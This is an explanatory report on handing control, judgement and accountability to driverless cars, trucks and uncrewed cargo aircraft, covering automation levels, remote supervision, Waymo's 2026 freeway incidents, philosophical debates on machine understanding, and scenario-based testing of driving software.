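# Handing judgement and responsibility to autonomous vehicles: what can be delegated, and what trust requires

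## What is handed over when a machine drives or flies

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or aircraft that can make a journey with nobody aboard to steer it. In a car or truck, the hardware and software that do all the driving, within set limits, are called an automated driving system. Aircraft have flown on autopilot for about a century with a pilot in the cockpit to watch over it, and developers are now removing that pilot. People in a number of American and Chinese cities can hail a driverless taxi, some trucks haul freight across Texas with nobody in the cab, and several companies are testing cargo aircraft that they intend to fly with nobody in the cockpit. The company or person that runs such a vehicle as a service is its operator. Before an operator puts one into service, somebody has to decide how much of the driver's or pilot's job the machine can take on.

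### Two trips

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. A passenger orders a car through an app. The car arrives with the driver's seat empty, takes the passenger to the destination, and then leaves for its next job. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts the average California ride at 4.25 miles, using data from the state's utilities regulator for July to September 2026. Occasionally the car stops and someone remotely helps it continue. That happened 161,824 times in California in those three months, or about once every 200 miles.

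A human driver watches the road, guesses what a cyclist will do next, picks a speed and a gap, and works the wheel and pedals. A driving examiner marks these tasks, but the driver also notices a strange smell from the engine, obeys a police officer who waves traffic through a red light, and looks after a passenger who falls ill. After a crash, the driver stays at the scene, calls for help and gives an account to the police, the insurer and perhaps a court.

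Freight flights with an empty cockpit are not yet routine in the United States, so the nearest example is a test. In November 2023 the Californian company Reliable Robotics flew a modified Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft common in regional freight, for about twelve minutes near the town of Hollister with nobody aboard. A pilot supervised from a control centre about 80 kilometres away, according to AGI's *Gli ex ingegneri di SpaceX che sviluppano gli aerei senza pilota* (2026). The company now plans cargo flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado, using an autopilot that it says handles taxi, take-off, cruise and landing.

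The pilot who used to sit in that Caravan did all of those things by hand or watched the autopilot do some of them. The pilot also checked the weather and the loading, looked out for other aircraft, talked to air traffic control, steered around storms, and chose a field to land in if the engine quit.

### Control, judgement, understanding and accountability

Talk of "handing over the driving" runs together four things that can come apart.

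Control is the operation of the vehicle from moment to moment: steering, speed, altitude. Machines are already good at much of it.

Judgement is deciding what to do, with regard to what is at stake, when rules, data or goals do not settle it. American aviation rules provide for it by letting the pilot in command depart from them in an emergency that calls for immediate action. The pilot is then accountable for explaining that decision. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, points out that this power belongs to the pilot in command and not to the airline. It leaves open whether someone who programs the response in advance has exercised the same power. Unlike the pilot, the programmer has to weigh the danger months earlier, for an emergency that nobody has seen.

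Understanding means grasping what a situation is and why it matters well enough to act rightly in new cases. Whether this takes anything more than correct behaviour is disputed, but it clearly takes more than control. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo says the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions. The cars there steered well enough to avoid hitting anything, but most drivers would have seen that they should not be in the zone at all.

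Accountability, the duty to explain an outcome to others and bear the consequences, can stay where it was when control moves. A pilot who switches on the autopilot gives it control of the aircraft's course but still answers for the flight. Blanks and colleagues also describe a case that doesn't depend on being able to take control back at any moment, as the pilot can. An airline that sends its aircraft to an outside repair shop still answers for the state the engine comes back in, even though its own staff may never touch it. Lacher, Wing and colleagues (2025) reason the same way in the NASA study *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, and hold that accountability must rest with people or organisations however much a machine does.

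Both of these aviation papers use "responsibility" for the duty to carry an assigned task through to the end. When they say that responsibility can pass to a machine, they mean that the task can. Moral responsibility, by contrast, is being a fitting target of blame or praise for an act or its result. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or face a penalty. A company can be liable for a crash that was no one's moral fault.

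### Levels, limits and the safe stop

The usual vocabulary for cars comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose standard J3016 divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who acts if it fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings or brief emergency help at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed, but not both | Driver | Driver |
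| 2 | Steering and speed together | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | The whole driving task, within limits | System | A person, on request |
| 4 | The whole driving task, within limits | System | System |
| 5 | The whole driving task, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Waymo's taxis operate at level 4. The levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the machine, not how well the machine drives. A shuttle that drives slowly around one car park with nobody aboard is level 4, but it may be a far simpler machine than a level 2 car that can handle most city streets while a driver supervises.

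The "limits" in the table are what the industry calls the operational design domain: the roads or airspace, weather, speeds and times in which the system is approved to work. Developers tend to widen it in steps. The trucking company Aurora began with daytime runs between Dallas and Houston, then added night driving and the road west to El Paso (Jacobs, 2026, *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*). Regulators can also shrink it. After the November incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred it until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The cars still run on surface streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Waymo suspended freeway rides in other states too.

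When the system fails or leaves its operating domain, the fallback is either for a person to take over or for the machine to bring itself to a safe state, normally a safe stop for a car. J3016 calls this state a "minimal risk condition". Since May 2026 Texas has required commercial driverless vehicles to be able to reach one. The requirement matters a good deal there because Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over. Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026) describes a button that stops the car and connects the passenger to an operator.

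How safely a car can stop depends on where it is. It can usually stop safely on the hard shoulder, but not on a railway crossing. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to include a landing.

Aviation has its own scales. One, from a group of national regulators called JARUS, also runs from 0 to 5 but rates each function of an aircraft separately. At level 3 a person monitors the function and steps in as needed. At level 4 the person may look away until the machine raises an alert, and at level 5 nobody can intervene in real time. Parts of ordinary airliners already seem to be at the top of this scale. On most modern jet engines a digital controller sets the fuel flow with no manual override, and Lacher and colleagues note that if the controller fails, the engine fails.

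### People at a distance

An empty driver's seat does not mean that no human is involved, and the remote jobs differ in who is driving.

In remote assistance, a distant person responds to a vehicle's requests for help or suggests a path, while the vehicle keeps control. A Waymo stopped behind a badly parked lorry might get this kind of help. By Hubbard's figures, the need for it grows with miles driven rather than the number of rides, and nearly half of Waymo's California miles are driven without a passenger. In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes over a video link. While this lasts, the car has a human driver who depends on the connection.

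A remote pilot is a person on the ground who supervises or commands an aircraft in flight. How directly they control the aircraft varies. The remote pilot of a Global Hawk, a large military surveillance drone, can send it new waypoints or a new heading but cannot move its control surfaces directly. A small drone's pilot may fly it with two sticks. *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System* (Oxford, 2026) describes the remote pilot of Reliable's Caravan, who is responsible for the aircraft's safety and responds to air traffic control. That pilot has much more responsibility than a Waymo helper, even if they use the controls no more often.

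Under British aviation law, an operation is autonomous only if the remote pilot is unable to intervene. The Law Commission's consultation *Aviation Autonomy* (2024) follows this definition. If a pilot could still step in while the aircraft follows its programme, the flight is automated. Companies use the words more loosely. Case's *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight* reports on a 5,148-kilometre tour of the United States, flown in stages by a Caravan from the aircraft maker Joby. The safety pilot aboard never touched the controls, and another on the ground was in charge of the operation and could change the flight plan. Because these pilots could intervene, the flight was automated under the British definition.

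The Law Commission admits that the line between remotely piloted and autonomous flight is not perfectly clear. A remotely piloted aircraft needs some way to keep flying without its pilot when the radio link drops, such as a programmed return to base. Official guidance says that this alone does not make the flight autonomous.

### From sensor data to a manoeuvre

A driverless car runs through the same chain of steps many times a second. The first is perception, in which software turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The software also works out where the car is, often by matching sensor readings to a detailed map. The next step is prediction, in which the software lists several things each moving object might do and gives each a probability. For example, a cyclist coming up behind a parked van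 will probably brake, but may swing out around it.

The planner generates candidate paths for the car and scores them against the predicted movements of other road users. Suppose a cyclist has a 5 per cent chance of swinging out, and the planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 points to a collision and one point to each second of delay. If holding speed would cause a collision whenever the cyclist swings out, its expected penalty is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 points. If slowing down removes the danger and loses two seconds, its penalty is 2 points. The planner therefore chooses to slow down, and a controller converts the chosen path into steering and braking. These numbers are invented and real planners are far more elaborate, but somebody still has to choose the weights, or the driving examples from which the system learns them, so a good deal of human judgement goes into the system well before the car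 encounters a cyclist.

The learned components are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. They do most of the perception and prediction in current cars and a growing share of the planning. Some developers, including Tesla, train networks to handle most of the steps between camera images and driving commands. Others keep separate stages, with hand-written checks that can reject a path. Learned components are hard to approve because inspecting them reveals little about how they will behave. An engineer can read a rule about construction cones, but has to test a network to find out how it responds to an unfamiliar arrangement of them.

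### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Robotaxis are well ahead of other autonomous vehicles in deployment. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 US cities (InsideEVs, *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*), up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Its cars have driven more than 300 million autonomous miles (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

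On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless vehicles, including 773 Cybercabs, while Waymo had 1,321. But Tesla's numbers need more careful reading, because Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) warns that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. The Cybercab opened to the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November.

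Driverless trucks are already on the road, but in small numbers. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June. Early in the year the company had 30 trucks, only 10 of them fully driverless, and it expected to have more than 200 by the end of 2026. Their appeal is that they don't have to stop for rest. Aurora's 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes about 15 hours. Federal rules allow a truck driver 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour rest, so a lone driver at the same pace would need more than 25 hours.

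Large uncrewed cargo aircraft are mostly still in test flights. Reliable Robotics expects American approval to fly with no pilot aboard to take at least three years, and it will keep a pilot in the cockpit during its first commercial phase. In China, the W5000, which can carry five tonnes, made a 30-minute test flight on 14 November. Its maker's target for commercial service is the end of 2027, according to Global Times' *China-developed world's largest unmanned cargo aircraft W5000 completes test flight* (2026). A 20-tonne design, the Huanying 60, is in development. As with trucks, part of the appeal is more frequent trips without limits on working hours, as an aviation editor notes in WAM's *World's first 20-tonne-payload uncrewed cargo aircraft enters engineering development phase in China* (2026).

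### The decisions in order

A person who has to approve one of these handovers, or judge someone else's approval, needs to decide:

1. What the job requires by way of understanding, beyond skilled control.
2. Which tests would show that a vehicle can recognise the situations it will meet, including ones its developers did not foresee.
3. How safe is safe enough. For cars this means choosing a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in comparable places, and asking whether a record such as Waymo's beats it. It also means demanding a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
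4. For a cargo aircraft that flies around the clock, what will do each part of the absent pilot's work.
5. How much to rely on remote helpers and supervisors, who may have many vehicles to look after and little time to react.
6. Whether any moral responsibility can pass to the device, or whether all of it stays with people.
7. Who will answer in law for a crash, and whether that party has the means to prevent one.
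8. What evidence should widen the permission, narrow it or end it.
9. Which parts of the job to hand over in the end, and on what conditions.

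## What understanding the job requires

Two patrol cars with their rear lights flashing are moving slowly up a California freeway, swinging from the left lane to the right and back. The traffic behind them bunches up. Each time they swing right, the left lane opens for a few seconds.

Californian officers call this a traffic break. Police use it to clear debris, let construction vehicles onto a busy road or keep cars away from a visiting dignitary, and it usually lasts a minute or two, according to Utah Highway Patrol's *Traffic Slow Downs*. Drivers are supposed to slow down, stay behind the patrol car and wait until the officer turns off the lights or pulls aside. The Waymo that tried to get past a traffic break on 6 November edged towards a gap, paused, and moved back into line only after officers had closed the gap, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It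 Didn't Go Well*.

### What a good driver grasps

First, the driver recognises that police are at work and that they are keeping a stretch of the left lane empty. Software that looks only for free space would treat that stretch as an opening.

The driver also works out what the officers intend. An officer who steers a patrol car in slow, even sweeps across every lane is signalling to the drivers behind. In ABC30's *Know the Road with the CHP*, a highway patrol sergeant explains that the aim is to slow traffic to a safe speed before it reaches a hazard, so that an officer can remove the hazard. Similar movements can have other explanations. A weaving car might have a drunk driver, and a patrol car changing lanes with its lights on might be trying to reach a crash.

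The driver can tell from the intention what will happen next. The patrol cars will slow further and may stop. If anyone tries to pass through the gap, a police car will probably move into it.

A driver may not be able to see what is at stake. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* says that workers were standing on the freeway ahead on 6 November, while other reports mention only debris. A driver in the queue doesn't need to know which account is right. Waiting takes two minutes and passing could kill someone, so even a small chance of people on the road is reason enough to wait.

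A driver who has never seen a traffic break can still notice that they don't know what is going on, and that the police presumably do. Staying behind the police is safe under almost any explanation of what they are doing.

A surprising amount of understanding the job is recognizing patterns. In the Los Angeles Times' *When CHP Slows Down Traffic, It Has Good Reason* (1996), a reader complained that officers kept swerving across the freeway and making everyone late "for no apparent reason". She had slowed down each time, as everybody else had, without knowing why. Automotive Fleet's *A Traffic Break in Utah* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles has written steps for drivers to follow in these traffic breaks, starting with switching on their hazard lights. For a standard traffic break, it would be enough for an engineer to train a network to spot the pattern and add a rule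 against passing a police car that is weaving with its lights on.

A driver needs judgement when the scene differs from the standard one. One patrol car might turn off its lights while the other keeps weaving, or an ambulance might come up behind and be able to get through only if the driver pulls forward beside the police. In cases like these, the rule either doesn't cover the situation or leads to a bad result, so the driver has to work out what to do from the rule's purpose. The letter-writer might have struggled here, since she didn't know that purpose.

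*LERA* (2026), a paper on automated systems, instead treats judgement as the question of whether a system should act at all, which comes before any calculation of how to act best. In a car whose planner scores candidate paths, the judgement would be that passing the police should not be among the candidates. An engineer could get the same behaviour by attaching a very large penalty to that path, but *LERA* rejects this as reducing judgement to parameter tuning. Both approaches make the car behave the same way when the right penalty has been set, but the problem is scenes for which nobody thought to set one.

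An outside observer can struggle to tell whether a car failed to recognise something or failed to weigh it properly. When Waymo recalled its fleet in June, it said in its filing that the cars might drive into freeway construction zones because they did not recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026)). The two failures need different remedies. If a car has already identified the cones but drives between them to avoid a lorry, training it on more pictures of cones won't help.

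### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that no machine then built or planned could do the second kind of work. He divided intelligence into reckoning, which computers excel at, and judgement, which he thought they lacked altogether.

Before turning to computers, Smith compares a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, with an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water. The islands are easy to count on the map, but in the photograph, as the London Review of Books' *insanely complicated hopelessly inadequate* explains, it is hard to say where one island ends or exactly how many there are. An intelligent creature therefore has to divide the world into objects itself.

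Early AI programs skipped this step. Their programmers supplied ready-made objects and rules for reasoning about them, which could produce absurd results. Elliott Hauser's review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a system that might recommend putting an infected kidney in boiling water, which would cure the infection but kill the patient. Neural networks start from something more like the photograph and find patterns in the detail. Smith considered this a great advance, but not enough.

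Smith used the example of a USB stick to explain what was missing. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A, but just before it does so, a trickster swaps in a different stick. The computer copies the file anyway. In a passage quoted in Drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), Smith says the real problem is that the computer cannot distinguish one particular stick from "whatever is in the slot".

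When a cyclist disappears behind a parked van and a different cyclist comes out at the other end, tracking software can give the second cyclist the first one's label. A human driver could make the same mistake, but the driver knows that there is a fact about which cyclist this is, and that their own belief about it may be wrong.

Smith calls this attitude deference, meaning that when the representation and the world disagree, the world takes precedence. He adds that a system must care about the difference, which requires having something at stake. He borrowed the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn". Manipulating representations without this commitment is reckoning, however well it is done. Judgement, in the definition Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in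 ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation.

That asks for much more than deciding well where the rules run out, which a machine might conceivably do while caring about nothing.

Smith was terrified that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would expect nothing more of human thought. He was also terrified that "we will rely on reckoning systems in situations that require genuine judgment", which is the worry for anyone who has to approve a driverless vehicle. Hauser reports that he advised keeping human judgement involved wherever such systems are in use. Smith doubted that explanations from these systems could replace that judgement, because putting an explanation in human terms compresses the fine detail back into a few crude categories.

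Smith did not claim that a machine could never have judgement. Schrier points out in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* that Smith objected to existing ways of building AI, not to intelligence being artificial. Mitchell, a computer scientist who has written a book on AI, thinks his verdict on those methods still holds in 2026.

### The Chinese room and the expert driver

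John Searle's complaint about computers is older and more sweeping. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he imagines that he knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside hand him Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to hand back, identifying them only by shape. He doesn't know that he is being given stories and questions about them, or that he is answering the questions. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program does what he does, so Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

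One reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Another reply is that a computer could understand if it were put in a robot with cameras and wheels, which would connect its symbols to things. A driverless car is more or less that robot. Searle had already written that his car and his adding machine "understand nothing", and he thought that adding cameras would only give the computer more symbols.

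Even if Searle's Chinese room argument is right about minds, it gives no reason to expect an autonomous vehicle to crash. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. By the same stipulation, a Chinese room that drove would drive as well as a good driver. He was arguing against the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and he said he had no objection to computers as tools.

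*The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) describes how drivers perform at each stage of skill. A novice follows rules, such as changing into second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10, even on a hill, where the car stalls. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver on an off-ramp decides to focus on speed, considers the surface and the bend, and chooses between easing off and braking. A proficient driver who comes to a curve in the rain feels at once that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do. An expert lifts off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without having to decide.

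Dreyfus tested the idea on a chess master, Julio Kaplan, who had to add up numbers read out at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan still outplayed a slightly weaker master. Because the adding fully occupied his capacity for analysis, he must have been relying on something else. Dreyfus thinks it was a huge stock of situations that Kaplan could tell apart and respond to directly.

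This was a serious criticism of machines that drove by following rules, which is how Dreyfus pictured computers. It has less force against neural networks, which, like people, learn unwritten distinctions from examples. That leaves his claim about involvement, that learners get stuck at competence unless their mistakes hurt. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which those who stayed detached stopped improving. But that research is evidence about people, and neural networks improve without remorse because training adjusts them after each error.

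Dreyfus also accepts that experts go back to deliberating when a situation is unfamiliar. Many drivers are unfamiliar with traffic breaks. They handle them using what they know about police, roadworks and other people, most of which they learned outside driving.

### The case for judging by behaviour

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. The functionalist Daniel Dennett held that if crediting a system with beliefs and aims reliably predicts what it will do, then it has them in the only sense that matters. On this view, a driving system that acts rightly across enough new cases understands in the only sense that safety requires, because if it brakes for pedestrians, caring about them as well would not make them any safer.

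Several aviation writers reach the same conclusion without philosophical argument. AVweb's *Can A Computer Think Like A Pilot?* says that flying "doesn't take exceptional intelligence" and that pilots have romanticised the skill. It cites Garmin's Autoland, which can choose an airport and land there with very little computing power, and calls the question of whether a computer thinks like a human "utterly irrelevant" as long as it does intelligent things.

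Peter Garrison, in FLYING Magazine's *Pilotless*, discusses the emergencies that people usually raise in reply. Captain Sullenberger's landing on the Hudson was a smart decision, and the crew that steered a crippled DC-10 to Sioux City on engine thrust alone did something other pilots could not repeat in simulators. But Garrison thinks there are several doomed flights for every rescue. The crew of Eastern 401, for example, puzzled over a landing gear problem while the aircraft descended into the Everglades. A machine could rehearse freak emergencies thousands of times before encountering one.

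This argument is persuasive about handling the aircraft, where engineers know the physics and can simulate it. It is less persuasive about everything else, because a simulator produces only the emergencies that somebody has thought to put in it, or combinations of them. Garrison also expects machines to reach human-level judgement about weather, traffic and "a messy human world", but he gives much less support for that.

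Thomas Yarsley, in Air Facts Journal, proposes a rule-based system that does no learning. Yarsley treats a flight as a series of decisions to continue with the plan or modify it, and thinks the system can make them using two ranked priorities, safety first and arriving at the destination second. Taken strictly, that ranking would rule out every flight, since every flight adds some risk. The system also needs a way to weigh risk against arriving, which the ranking doesn't provide.

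One of Yarsley's readers describes an aircraft about to land with very little fuel and a passenger having a heart attack. Somebody mishears an instruction and starts to cross the runway just beyond the threshold. The reader would land slightly long and brake hard rather than go around. Both options are dangerous, so a pilot can't use the rule "safety first" to choose between them.

### Lacking judgement and failing

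Even if Smith is right that no current machine cares about anything, it doesn't follow that the machine will fail. We would also have to assume that some situations on the road call for actions that reckoning alone would not produce. Smith says that such situations exist, but he doesn't provide a way to identify them in advance. Driving may involve many of them or hardly any.

Wilson's review of Smith's *The promise of artificial intelligence* (2019) mentions six deaths in crashes of self-driving cars and suggests that some could have been avoided if the program had contained human judgement. Five of the six involved Teslas, which at that time had a driver at the wheel who was supposed to be watching the road, so someone capable of judgement was already in the car. Hauser complains that Smith says little about people who lack judgement. This omission matters for driving, because the alternative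 to the machine is often a tired driver using a phone.

The functionalist has a problem too, because "enough new cases" is still a finite set, and two systems that behave alike in all of them can behave differently in the next one. A human driving test has the same limit, since it takes less than an hour and rarely includes a flood or a police standoff. The examiner can still reasonably pass the learner, because someone who has lived among people for seventeen years can be expected to know what a man with a gun is. We can't assume the same of a machine just because it has passed the test.

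Smith's argument does have practical force here as a warning about extrapolation. A machine's skill in ordinary traffic is weaker evidence that it can handle odd scenes than a human driver's skill would be. Mitchell illustrates the point with a children's book in which the Muppet Grover tours a museum of everything in the whole wide world, comes to a door marked "Everything Else", and walks out into the street. Training data always leaves out some of what a car could meet on the road. But evidence can accumulate about how cars handle those situations. Waymo's 300 million miles must include a great many scenes that nobody planned, and each one that a car handles well makes the warning a little less worrying.

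### Speed past a school

Drivers choose a speed every few seconds, and each choice is a decision about other people's safety. Discussions of machine ethics often turn to trolley problems, in which a vehicle must choose whom to kill, but drivers almost never face one.

Suppose a car passing a school needs one second to detect a child and respond, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At *v* metres per second, it travels *v* metres in that second and another *v*²/14 metres while braking. From 20 mph (8.9 metres per second) it stops in just under 15 metres, and from 30 mph in about 26. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, a car travelling at 20 mph stops just short, but one travelling at 30 mph has barely begun to brake and hits the child at about 28 mph.

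Driving 200 metres at 20 mph takes seven and a half seconds longer than at 30 mph. Slowing to 15 mph adds another seven and a half seconds and reduces the stopping distance to 10 metres. Most people would probably think that worth the delay at half past three on a school day, with children on the pavement, but not at midnight in August. The speed limit sets a maximum, but no measurement can determine the correct speed below it, because that depends on how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

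Like the planner's other weights, that has to be settled before the car sets off. *How Driverless Cars Think* (2018), by two Carnegie Mellon University philosophers in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that when values compete, the technology does not determine which comes first, and more than one choice is defensible. People close to Google's early self-driving project reportedly said that its cars were designed to avoid situations that force last-minute value judgements. In *Driving at Perfection* (2012), the lawyer Bryant Walker Smith worried that such remarks made the cars and their designers sound infallible. A car that slows down early enough may never face an agonising choice, but deciding how early it should slow down also requires a value judgement.

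Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes ethical deliberation from ethical consequence in the abstract of a lecture (Smith, 2017), and the distinction fits this case well. The car's speed has ethical consequences, but any deliberation about it was done by people at the developer. An approver can ask what trade-off the developer chose, who agreed to it, and whether the car in fact drives more slowly when children are about. None of that requires the car to have judgement, but the car does need to pick up the signs that call for more care, including ones the developer did not list.

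### Narrowing the operating domain

If some scenes need judgement, one remedy is to keep the machine away from them. This works very well in places where somebody controls what comes in. A mine or a container terminal can fence its roads, train everyone who enters and forbid bicycles, so the machine encounters few unexpected situations.

Nobody has that control over a public street. A robotaxi kept off the freeway won't meet a traffic break at 65 mph, but it can still meet unusual situations on city streets. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a Waymo in Los Angeles that drove through a police standoff while officers held a suspect at gunpoint, and driverless cars in San Francisco that stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of junctions during a power cut. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*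 also reports trouble on flooded streets in Georgia and Texas and around a Fourth of July fireworks display.

Developers could exclude police standoffs from a car's operating domain, but the car would then have to recognise a standoff to detect that it had left the domain. So narrowing the domain cannot remove the need to recognise that something is wrong.

Limiting the conditions a vehicle operates in can make its mistakes less serious. At 20 mph, a car that can't interpret its surroundings has time to stop, though the cars that stopped in San Francisco junctions showed that it also needs to judge where to stop. Controlled airspace keeps out most of what wanders into a street, but an aircraft with the same problem can't stop.

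### Abilities to test

An approver doesn't have to settle the dispute between Smith and the functionalists, because both sides would refuse a vehicle that lacked the abilities below. A functionalist can treat these abilities as what understanding the job consists of, while a follower of Smith can treat them as the least that a machine without judgement would have to reproduce. Each ability can be seen in the vehicle's behaviour, provided that the scenes are new to it.

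| Ability | In the traffic break | Elsewhere on the road or in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a familiar thing in an unfamiliar form | A motorcycle officer runs the break | A child in a bulky costume crosses the road |
| Separates look-alikes that call for different actions | A patrol car is pushing through to a crash | A person at the kerb is waiting for a bus, not to cross |
| Acts on what people are trying to do | Leaves the lane empty because officers are keeping it empty | Waits for two people who are backing into the road with a sofa |
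| Allows for what it cannot see | Stays slow afterwards in case workers are still on the road | Brakes when a ball rolls out between parked cars |
| Foresees how others will respond to its own move | Expects officers to block the gap | Expects a pedestrian to step back if it creeps forward |
| Takes more care when more harm is possible | Gives up two minutes to avoid a small chance of hitting a worker | Passes a school more slowly at half past three than at midnight |
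| Departs from a rule when following it would defeat its purpose | Pulls forward to let an ambulance through | Crosses a solid line to get round a fallen tree |
| Corrects its picture when the world contradicts it | Its map shows four open lanes and the police have closed them | Two airspeed readings disagree |
| Notices that it does not know, and chooses a response that is safe in that place | Follows at a distance and asks for help | Clears the junction before it stops |

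## How to test whether a vehicle understands its situation

An approver can test an autonomous vehicle for far longer than a driving examiner tests a learner, both in a simulator and on the road, and can rerun a scene with one thing changed. But the approver still sees only the vehicle's behaviour, and has to infer from it what the vehicle would do in situations that weren't tested.

### Scenario examinations

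The most direct test puts the vehicle through a list of situations and checks that it copes with each. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, University of Michigan, October 2026) describes an examination of this kind, with a test of set skills, modelled on the human driving licence, followed by a long drive through simulated traffic. The examiner doesn't need to know how the vehicle works inside.

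The skills test grades each case by difficulty. When another car cuts in ahead, for example, the researchers use the gap and the difference in speed to calculate how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a collision. They compare the result with 11,701 cut-ins recorded in real traffic. A high-risk case requires harder braking than about 99 per cent of those human drivers used, and the examiner leaves out cases that none of them could have handled. Because learned software can behave differently when a case is repeated, the vehicle faces each one three times and fails if it collides even once.

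The first full candidate was Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that many researchers use. It passed 6 of the 14 skills, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, the vehicle hit the pedestrian in 79 per cent of runs. Perception errors can't explain this, because the researchers bypassed the software's perception stage and gave it the exact position of everything around the vehicle.

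Human drivers in Michigan crash about once in 333,000 miles, so a simulator that copied ordinary traffic would run for a very long time before a crash. For the long drive, Liu and colleagues therefore make the other simulated drivers behave dangerously more often than real ones do, and then correct for it. If a certain kind of cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles of real traffic and once in 100 miles of the simulation, for example, each crash it causes counts as one-thousandth of a crash. After about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, the corrected rate for Autoware was one crash in roughly 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

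Individual failures reveal more about a vehicle's understanding than its failure rate does. In the skills test, Autoware correctly decided whether to stop or go in all 40 traffic light cases. During the long drive, it had a green light for a left turn but stopped in the middle of the junction to give way to a car on the cross street, even though that car had a red light. Autoware takes traffic lights into account when deciding whether to go, but its prediction software ignores them, so it predicted that the other car would keep coming.

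On another lap the vehicle got stuck in a small roundabout, but only when a second car was in one particular position. The developers found and fixed an error in how the software replanned the vehicle's path. To a bystander, both failures would have looked like a car stopping for no reason.

Failing an examination is strong evidence that a vehicle doesn't understand its situation, but passing is much weaker evidence that it does. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on a track, where a robot platform pushed a dummy car or a dummy child into its path. The Tesla passed all ten cases. A car that fails one such case in four would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten in a row (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The track cases covered only two of the examination's 14 skills, and none of the 14 involves a school bus or a police officer directing traffic.

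### Paired scenes

A car that stops behind a school bus may have stopped because the bus's red lights are flashing, or only because something large is blocking its lane. An examiner can't tell which from one scene. If the examiner switches off the lights and changes nothing else, a car that responds to the lights should behave differently. The examiner can also change something that doesn't matter, such as the make of the bus, and check that the car's behaviour stays the same.

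| Scene | One change | Right response to the change |
|---|---|---|
| A school bus has its red lights flashing and children at its door | The children are out of sight behind the bus | Keep waiting |
| The same bus | The lights go off and the stop arm folds in | Check for children, then go |
| An officer in a junction holds up a hand | A van hides the officer | Keep waiting |
| A lorry stands in the lane at a red light | The light is green and the driver is unloading boxes | Go round when it is safe |
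| Rain has left a puddle across the road | The water covers the kerb and cars ahead are turning back | Stop short and find another way |

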